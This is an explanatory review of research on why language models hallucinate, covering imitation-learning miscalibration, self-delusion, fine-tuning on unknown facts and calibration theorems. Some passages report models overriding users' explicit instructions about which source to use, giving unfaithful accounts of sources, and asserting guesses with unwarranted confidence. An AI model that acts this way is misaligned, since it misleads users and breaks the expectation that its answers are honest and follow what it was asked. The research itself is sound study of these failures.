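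Instructions do not fully control whether a model uses the passage or its memory. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this with GPT-5.2. When the model was told to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its knowledge. When it was told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. GPT-5.2 therefore relied on memory when told to use the passage, and vice versa. Its reliance on the passage in the second test is partly excusable, because the questions had more than one defensible answer.

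Conflict with memorised facts made little difference when models had to copy a sentence from the passage. They could evidently find the passage's answer, which meets the first condition of the Codex paper's test for misalignment. The gap between Zhou's two instructions suggests that models can also detect which source the user wants, at least some of the time. An answer from memory can therefore be an alignment failure in the strong sense, even if it is true, when the user has explicitly asked for the passage's answer.

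*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes the preference for memorised facts to alignment training itself. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet faithfully reported 66.7 percent of official-sounding documents that contradicted its knowledge. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, only 10.3 percent of its responses to conflicting sources were faithful, often because it described the source as a parody or thought experiment. But further training affects models differently. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and increased it by 20.9 points in one version of Ministral 3.

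When a passage conflicts with a memorised fact, a better response is to report both answers and let the user decide, because a model often cannot determine whether the passage is false or the memorised fact is out of date. The largest Qwen2.5 model in Abbas's experiment reported both in a quarter of cases, with a warning that the source seemed wrong, while smaller models almost never did.

### Facts the model never learned

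Knowledge conflicts explain errors only where the model has memorised an answer. In Abbas's experiment, a mid-sized Qwen model kept the original value in 13.2 percent of cases where it could produce that value without the passages, and in 2.9 percent of cases where it could not. Changing how a model weighs its sources also doesn't help with a question that comes without a source, such as the one about Adam Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave different answers to that question, which suggests that it had no stored date to recall either.

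## Does imitating people teach a model to assert what it does not know?

People who write a birth date have usually looked it up, but a model answering from memory may have no date to recall. In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that this difference makes behavior cloning miscalibrated, because a model that imitates a better-informed person also imitates that person's confidence.

### Guessing what the writer knew

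Suppose a person writes a text *x* after seeing some information *h* that the model never receives. The most that training can teach the model is an average over everything the person might have seen:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random, weighted by its probability, and then writing what a person who had observed that value would write. The output therefore doesn't show that *h* was a guess.

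Suppose an archivist answers letters asking where people were born, and has a file on each person. One letter asks about Marta Vellin, the botanist invented earlier. Judging from the letter alone, her birthplace is 50 percent likely to be Ghent, 30 percent Bruges and 20 percent Antwerp. The archivist reads the file and names the town without qualification. A model that has learned from thousands of such replies, but has no files, names the three towns in those proportions, also without qualification, and is wrong 62 percent of the time. If 5 percent of the files are missing and the archivist answers those letters with "I don't know", the model will also give that answer to 5 percent of letters, although it has no file for any of them.

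In one sense this model is calibrated, because its probabilities correctly predict what the archivist will write. But its text is miscalibrated, because "She was born in Ghent" conveys near certainty while the model gives Ghent a probability of only 0.5.

Reference texts that contain details missing from their sources cause invention in the same way, but an annotator can find those details by comparing the two. Gao's argument also covers writers' unstated knowledge, which nobody can list. Developers could try to put everything the writer knew into the prompt, but the model will guess at anything they leave out and give no warning.

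The argument also applies to asking for information. A person with more common sense than the model needs fewer clarifying questions, so a model that imitates this person asks too few. Similarly, if both have the same information but the model is worse at mental arithmetic, it will use a calculator only as often as the person did, which is too rarely. If the model has more knowledge than the person, it gathers information it doesn't need, then makes a decision as poor as the person's without using its extra knowledge. Gao thought this case less dangerous, although it could lead developers to underestimate the model.

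Gao expected even superhuman models to assert what they do not know, because nothing in the imitation objective rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to its own knowledge. Reinforcement learning does reward this, since overconfidence lowers the reward, but it depends on a reward function that measures the right thing.

### The prize and the frog

A model can also treat its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in each box equally often. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert was told.

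Let *θ* be the box with the prize and *a* the box that the expert opens. An observer who sees the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The formula gives the right answer when the expert chooses the box. When the model has to choose without any information, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

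The correction is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, written do(*a*), instead of an observation. A random choice has the same chance of being box 1 wherever the prize is, so it carries no information:

$$P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12$$

The probability of finding the prize is then

$$P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a=1)\,P(\theta)=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

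With this correction, the model learns from what it finds in the box but not from having chosen it.

The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Their expert chose the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the model should lower its probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.20 to about 0.08. But an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best, so a model that treats its own choice like an expert's doubles the odds overall and raises the probability to 0.33. In three runs of 20 rounds, the deluded model settled on a wrong machine twice, while the corrected model ended up mostly choosing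 the best machine in all three.

Language models are in a similar position, because much of their training text comes from people who had information that the text doesn't show. A human author who has just stated Vellin's date of birth usually treats it as settled, and a model that has just invented the date may do the same. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. Chat models receive markers that separate their words from the user's, but the markers alone don't teach a model to discount its own claims, because the text in the model's turns during supervised fine-tuning usually comes from people or other models.

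Self-delusion resembles exposure bias, since both appear when a model continues from its own output, but the causes differ. Exposure bias comes from unfamiliar input and shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert. In the box example, the model already fits its data perfectly, because every record shows the expert finding a prize. Ortega and colleagues point out that self-delusion remains however powerful the model is and however much data it has. Even after a million demonstrations, the imitator would still find the prize only half the time. The theorem by Foster, Block and Misra doesn't rule this out, because it requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly, which is impossible if the expert acts on hidden information.

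To remove the delusion in training, Ortega and colleagues let the model act first, then ask the expert what the right action would have been. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the sequence continues from the model's own action. A fixed collection of texts does not allow this because it does not record what the expert would have done after the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such data as an open problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested a related remedy, fine-tuning the model on its own output, in a game about opening a padlock with a 15-bit code. The model could learn at most the first ten bits from its training data, and the fine-tuning reduced the delusion.

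It is unclear how much self-delusion contributes to chatbots' false statements. Ortega and colleagues expect it to have little effect where the prompt already reveals what the writer knew, and they did not measure the effect in a language model.

### Schulman's account of fine-tuning

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to supervised fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as holding a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from the graph. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains the answer, the model learns to give the right answer. But if an example asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model learns to answer without having the fact.

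The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model trains on the output of a larger one, as Alpaca did with output from OpenAI's models. The small model would learn to answer as fully as the large one, even though it has fewer facts.

Imitation can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg (2023) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a written version of the argument, that a model copying GPT's answers may learn to abstain on facts it knows because GPT did not know them. Training a model to answer "I don't know" when it knows the fact would have the same effect.

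Goldberg also describes two possible effects of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model might memorise that answer, which would do no harm but wouldn't help with other questions. Or it might generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Commenters on the note objected that fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, so it might add the fact, as pretraining does. One also pointed out that the supervised fine-tuned models in the InstructGPT paper hallucinated less than the base models. That result is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument than it appears, because the paper measured made-up information in tasks with a supplied text, and his argument is about answers from memory.

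### Training on known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture, which they trace to Schulman and Gao among others. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions built from Wikidata, a database of facts.

They first had to find out which facts the model had learned. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if every greedy answer was right, "maybe known" if only some were, and "weakly known" if only sampled answers were ever right. A fact was "unknown" if all 170 answers were wrong, and about 36 percent of the facts were unknown. The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, but it never placed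 Benedict in Hubbard County, answering instead with places such as Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples from each category and tested it on new questions. They measured accuracy at the best stopping point, which came after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and after 50 passes, when the model reproduced all its training answers. Because these models always gave an answer, any loss of accuracy meant more false answers.

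| Training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, early stop | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before fine-tuning. Long training on highly known facts caused almost no loss of accuracy, so long training alone did not cause the errors.

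Gekhman and colleagues also trained on mixtures, and found that a simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, and *N_kn* and *N_unk* are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. In a dataset that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Training on where unfamiliar places are located can also worsen answers to other types of question, such as who founded a company. For seven types of question absent from training, the coefficient for unknown examples was −3.0. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis.

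The harm may be much smaller in practice than the 50-pass results suggest. The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones, and at the best stopping point it had learned only a few of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. This supports early stopping as a remedy, but when a developer trains on many tasks at once, the best stopping point may differ between them. Llama 3's developers matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining as a precaution.

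Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions, which made up half of the training examples, and replacing their answers with "I don't know". The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of all test questions that the models then answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined.

| Label on unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
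| The true answer | Early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half but also reduced right answers by 4 to 7 points. Both versions used maximum-likelihood training, so behavior cloning can teach abstention if the demonstrations match the information the model has. The model also mostly abstained where it should on questions outside the training set, so it must have had some signal that it lacked those facts. In these cases a wrong answer meets the conditions for an alignment failure in the strong sense, because modest fine-tuning was enough to make the same model abstain.

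### What a model copies when it lacks the answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a more detailed account. When a model can't work out the answers to its unfamiliar training examples, it can still lower its loss by learning what those answers are like in general. The best it can do is a single "blind guess", the distribution that minimises the total loss on the unfamiliar examples *D_unf*:

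$$P_{\text{unf}}(y)=\arg\min_{P(y)}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P(y),s_i)$$

Here *x_i* is a question, *s_i* is its training answer, and *L* is the loss. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this guess for any unfamiliar new question.

They tested the prediction by training Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions that differed only in their unfamiliar examples. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Assigning equal probability to B and C gives an average loss of 0.69 on those unfamiliar questions, compared with 1.39 for assigning equal probability to all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters,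 and the second model's approached half B and half C.

The researchers repeated the experiment with trivia questions and three sets of training labels. The model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. The third set had as many "I don't know" labels but assigned them without regard to familiarity, and the model trained on it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Schulman's account implies this withholding, and the result means that adding refusals to the data does not by itself teach a model when to refuse.

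Changing the objective had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning that gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when it scored 0, they abstained. The models contained the same facts in both cases, so the reward determined whether a lack of knowledge led to a false statement.

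For long answers, the researchers needed a reward model to judge each claim, and it had the same weakness when trained on GPT-3.5's writing. Its training data gave high scores to claims that it could not assess, so it overrated unfamiliar claims. A reward model trained on Llama 2's own writing, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not overrate them. The share of true facts in biographies was 47 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 53 percent after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64 percent with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 percent. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model described the show only as a series of short films with puppets.

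### Fitting the answers to the model

If unfamiliar answers cause the problem, training text that stays within a model's knowledge should reduce hallucination, even if other available text is more accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *FLAME*, which examines why standard alignment training often makes models state more false facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model either on its own text or on text from a version of it that could look up documents. The second kind of text made the model's output less factual, probably because it contained facts that the model lacked. Lin and colleagues also proposed supervised fine-tuning and preference training that take factuality into account, which made responses more factual without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions.

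*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of fitting training answers to a model, using the open models Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. One method, Evidence Rewrite, checks the base model's output against outside evidence. Another, Recall Rewrite, keeps a claim only if the base model can recall it consistently. Recall Rewrite improved factuality the most and also made the models better at refusing questions they could not answer. This is what Schulman's account predicts. But deleting claims may also shorten the training answers, and a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

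Training on unfamiliar examples can also make a model worse at using knowledge it already has. *PRISM* (2026) reviews earlier work in which training on poorly stored facts led models to pay less attention to the specific subject of a question. These models gave generic, plausible answers even when they had stored the correct ones.

### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to Schulman's account in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the main 2024 finding with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained on known facts only.

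They then asked whether the model had learned to guess or had forgotten facts because new ones interfered with them. They taught it invented places and the countries they were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". All the facts were new to the model, so a habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so it had enough capacity to store them.

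Kaplan and colleagues also made partly realistic names by replacing one or two tokens with random ones. They measured how closely the base model's internal representations of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
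| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as a memory that links each subject to an answer. If the model learns that a new subject *j* goes with answer *a_j*, the score of an answer *y* for an old subject *h* changes by roughly

$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},k_{x_h}\rangle$$

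where η is the size of the training step. The first pair of angle brackets measures how strongly the step favours answer *y*, and the second measures how much the internal representations of the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also moves Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names in similar ways. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

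If interference causes the damage, developers can avoid it while still teaching new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model. The model learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on known ones fell by only about 2 points. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training data, where new facts are mixed with other material. This left accuracy on known facts 2.6 points below the base model's, while fine-tuning with the penalty left it 3.1 points above. The harm from realistic fine-tuning data was therefore modest, at least in this small model.

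These results are good evidence that much of the lost accuracy in Gekhman's experiment was forgetting. They also fit the smaller harm to other types of question, whose subjects presumably overlap less with the training examples. But Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their measure doesn't cover questions about facts the model never learned, such as an unfamiliar person's birthday. Kang's experiments do cover such questions, and the model copied whatever its unfamiliar examples had taught it, whether a letter, a false answer or "I don't know". Interference seems to explain why fine-tuning damages facts the model has learned, and imitation seems to explain how it responds to questions about facts it hasn't. A model may also learn to guess only about subjects that look like random identifiers,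 in which case such subjects would be a weak test of guessing about real people and places.

### Guesses before any fine-tuning

The guessing must begin before fine-tuning. PaLM 2-S placed Benedict in Louisiana and New Mexico before Gekhman and colleagues had fine-tuned it. Their prompts contained four questions with answers, which encouraged the model to answer a fifth, but no one had yet trained it on facts chosen because it didn't know them.

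This is a problem for Schulman's account if it is meant to explain all hallucination, but it fits Gao's, because pretraining is also behavior cloning. The people who wrote web pages had memories, notes and reference books that the model doesn't have, and they rarely wrote that they didn't know someone's birthday. Fine-tuning can teach the model to abstain or reinforce its guessing, depending on the examples, but the base model has already learned to continue a question with an answer.

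## Would a model trained on error-free text still hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained only on true statements must still produce falsehoods if its probabilities are calibrated. They could estimate the rate of these falsehoods from the training text. So although web text contains many false statements, a base model's wrong guesses need not be copies of them.

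Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, from systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn. One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened, even if every lunch in its training text was real.

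The original proof did not cover prompts or abstention. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025, in a new proof based on a link between generating statements and classifying them as valid or invalid.

### Using a language model as a classifier

Suppose each plausible statement gives a possible birthday for one of 1,000 people. Each person has one valid date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The source of the training text mentions everyone equally often, but the training sample happens to include only 800 people. The model reproduces those 800 dates correctly. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

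In a test of this model, half the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are random errors. The model classifies a statement as valid if it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/364,000, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Each of the 800 learned birthdays has a probability of 1/1,000, so the model classifies it as valid. Each date for the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, slightly below the threshold, so the model rejects all of these dates, including the 200 true birthdays. Those true birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the classification error is 10 percent.

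When the same model writes birthdays, it picks one of those 200 people a fifth of the time, and it gets 364 out of every 365 of their dates wrong. Its generation error is therefore 19.9 percent, about twice its classification error.

The general proof considers the two mistakes a classifier can make:

- It can accept a false statement. Each error appears in the test with a probability of 1/(2|*E*|), where |*E*| is the number of errors. A false statement that passes has a generation probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.
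- It can reject a valid statement. If a share *q* of the source text falls below the threshold, these rejections make up *q*/2 of the test. A calibrated model also generates statements from below the threshold a share *q* of the time. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so all the valid ones together account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The rest of the share *q* must be errors.

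Adding the two cases gives the paper's Corollary 1:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here *err* is the probability that a generated statement is false, and *err_iiv* is the error on the "is it valid" test. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the source text that does. In the example both shares are 80 percent, so *δ* is 0. The middle term is 0.003, and the bound is 19.7 percent, just under the true rate of 19.9 percent.

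### Why training keeps the calibration term small

A model can avoid all errors by copying training documents word for word, or by writing "I don't know" in place of every birthday it hasn't learned. In the example, all of the output from either kind of model would lie above the threshold, compared with 80 percent of the source text. This makes *δ* equal to 0.2, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

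Maximum-likelihood training works against both. Whenever new text from the source gives one of the 200 missing birthdays, these models have assigned it a probability of zero, and the penalty is infinite. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss also penalises milder miscalibration. They multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor *s*, rescale all the probabilities to add up to one, and find that

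$$\delta=\left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

where *L* is the average loss and *p̂_s* is the adjusted model. If *δ* is not zero, the loss has a slope, so some adjustment would lower it. Suppose 90 percent of a model's output lies above the threshold, but only 80 percent of the source text does. Shrinking the high probabilities until they account for 80 percent of the output lowers the average loss by about 0.04. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with a small *δ*, and OpenAI's published measurements for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning fit this expectation.

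Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a *δ* of 0 without having learned anything.

### Facts that appear only once

To apply the corollary to real text, we have to estimate how many facts the training sample missed. Kalai and Vempala did this by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. If we remove a document at random, the chance that no other document covers the same person is 2 in 10. The chance that an eleventh document will be about someone new is therefore roughly 20 percent.

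Kalai and colleagues call this figure the singleton rate, *sr*. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. In the ten documents, two of the four people appear once, so the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 percent, rather than half. The theorem is about questions that the training text never answers, and it uses the singletons only to estimate how much is missing. A real model may also fail to retain a fact it saw once.

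Theorem 2 assumes that each question *c* has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. Nothing in the training text gives any information about the answers it leaves out, so one can imagine drawing them after training has finished. No classifier can then do better than chance on them. Its expected error is one half, and doubling this gives the whole missing share. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

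$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. The third term allows for an unrepresentative training sample.

If the model is calibrated, the singleton rate is 20 percent, and there are 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the bound is about 18 percent. The second term subtracts 2/364, or 0.5 points, and the third subtracts (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.5 points. The paper's informal version, that the model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays, omits these corrections, which matter more for smaller samples.

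Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen, and on other questions it either abstains or guesses evenly among the possible answers. The last column gives an upper limit on this model's error rate, which again holds with 99 percent probability.

| Training examples | Allowance for the sample | Lower bound for any calibrated model | Upper bound for the memorise-and-guess model |
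|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The figure at one million examples is low because the proof is conservative, so it doesn't show that smaller training sets cause less hallucination. The memorise-and-guess model would probably still be wrong close to 20 percent of the time.

### Where the theorem does not apply

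The bound is uninformative when the singleton rate is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, give the example of country capitals, nearly all of which appear many times and which models rarely get wrong. Book and article titles also tend to appear repeatedly, on personal web pages and in publication indexes, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The theorem does not explain these invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

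The bound is also uninformative when there are few wrong answers. If Marta Vellin could only have been born in Ghent, Bruges or Antwerp, there are two wrong answers, so the second term is 2/2, and subtracting it brings the bound to zero or below.

Systematic errors have a different cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and counted one. Both models were presumably trained on similar text with plenty of correct spelling, so V3 probably fails because it processes chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. This flaw is repairable, as the defect view describes.

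Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to contradict a source text it has been given, because a program can compare the output with the source and discard unsupported claims. Their argument therefore covers factuality but not faithfulness to a source.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Both versions of the theorem allow for AI systems that never hallucinate, despite the original paper's title. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating by using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstaining on everything else. This program would be badly calibrated to ordinary text, where people rarely answer a question by admitting ignorance. The researchers therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which maximum-likelihood training keeps calibrated.

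Adding abstentions to the training text would not be enough to prevent hallucination, because the theorem already allows for them. Like the model that imitates the archivist, a calibrated model can abstain as often as its source text does and still guess most of the answers it lacks.

A separate argument from computability theory leads to a stronger conclusion. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the argument, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof. The proof lists all possible models as *h₀*, *h₁*, *h₂*, … and all possible inputs as *s₀*, *s₁*, *s₂*, …, then defines the "true" answer to each input *sᵢ* as something other than what model *hᵢ* outputs. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input, however well it was trained.

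The proof is valid for any architecture, but it has little bearing on ordinary hallucination. It defines the truth to differ from the models' outputs, whereas an ordinary fact such as Kalai's birthday does not depend on what DeepSeek outputs. It guarantees only one error per model, possibly on an input nobody would ever type, and does not show how often errors occur. It also counts "I don't know" as wrong whenever the constructed truth is something else, so it rules out a model that answers everything correctly but not one that abstains when it lacks the answer. Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer it in every case, but they too require the model to answer yes or no.

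Even if calibration forces base models to hallucinate, giving it up would not be enough to prevent hallucination, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, as Kalai and Vempala assume, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. For example, a model that always picks the most probable date is badly calibrated, but it is still wrong about nearly every birthday it has not seen.

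Das and Srivastava also addressed the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Without an extra assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually disappears. The new bounds depend on how much the model innovates rather than on corpus size. In this theory, however, a statement counts as true if the source of the training text could have produced it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct fact that could never appear there would count as a hallucination.

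### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears only once a "monofact". Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. All the facts were true, but a model could still combine parts of different facts into a false one. As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Hallucination rose more slowly than the monofact share because miscalibration rose too, and the theory's bound subtracts miscalibration.

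The researchers then fine-tuned four older language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on invented biographies. Hallucination was again lower when fewer facts appeared only once. They also tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination, which the formula allows. Late in training a small T5 model, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times each. Hallucination fell by about 40 percent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. Ordinary training continued to improve accuracy slightly but left hallucination high.

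This remedy is less promising for chatbots than it appears. In the GPT-2 models, which have the same general design as most chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent, and doing both had almost no effect. Miao and Kearns also measured hallucination in text the models wrote without a prompt. A model can improve on that measure by writing more often about facts it has learned well, which would not help a user who asks about someone obscure. The published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

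The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true has attracted criticism as well. In science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a "frontier" of plausible statements that the training data neither establishes nor rules out. If a model's statements from this frontier have an average probability *γ* of being true, then

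$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When *γ* is 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination from the frontier, and when *γ* is 0.1, it makes one for every nine such hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results newer than the models' knowledge. Models whose training sets had more facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, so repeating examples to reduce hallucination might also reduce discoveries.

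### Clean data, decoding and the objective

The theorem contradicts the defect view's expectation that clean data and better decoding would prevent hallucination. It assumes error-free training text, and no decoding method can identify the right date among 365 equally probable ones. Hallucination does not require exposure bias either, because, as Kalai and Vempala note, predicting one token at a time is statistically the same task as modelling whole documents.

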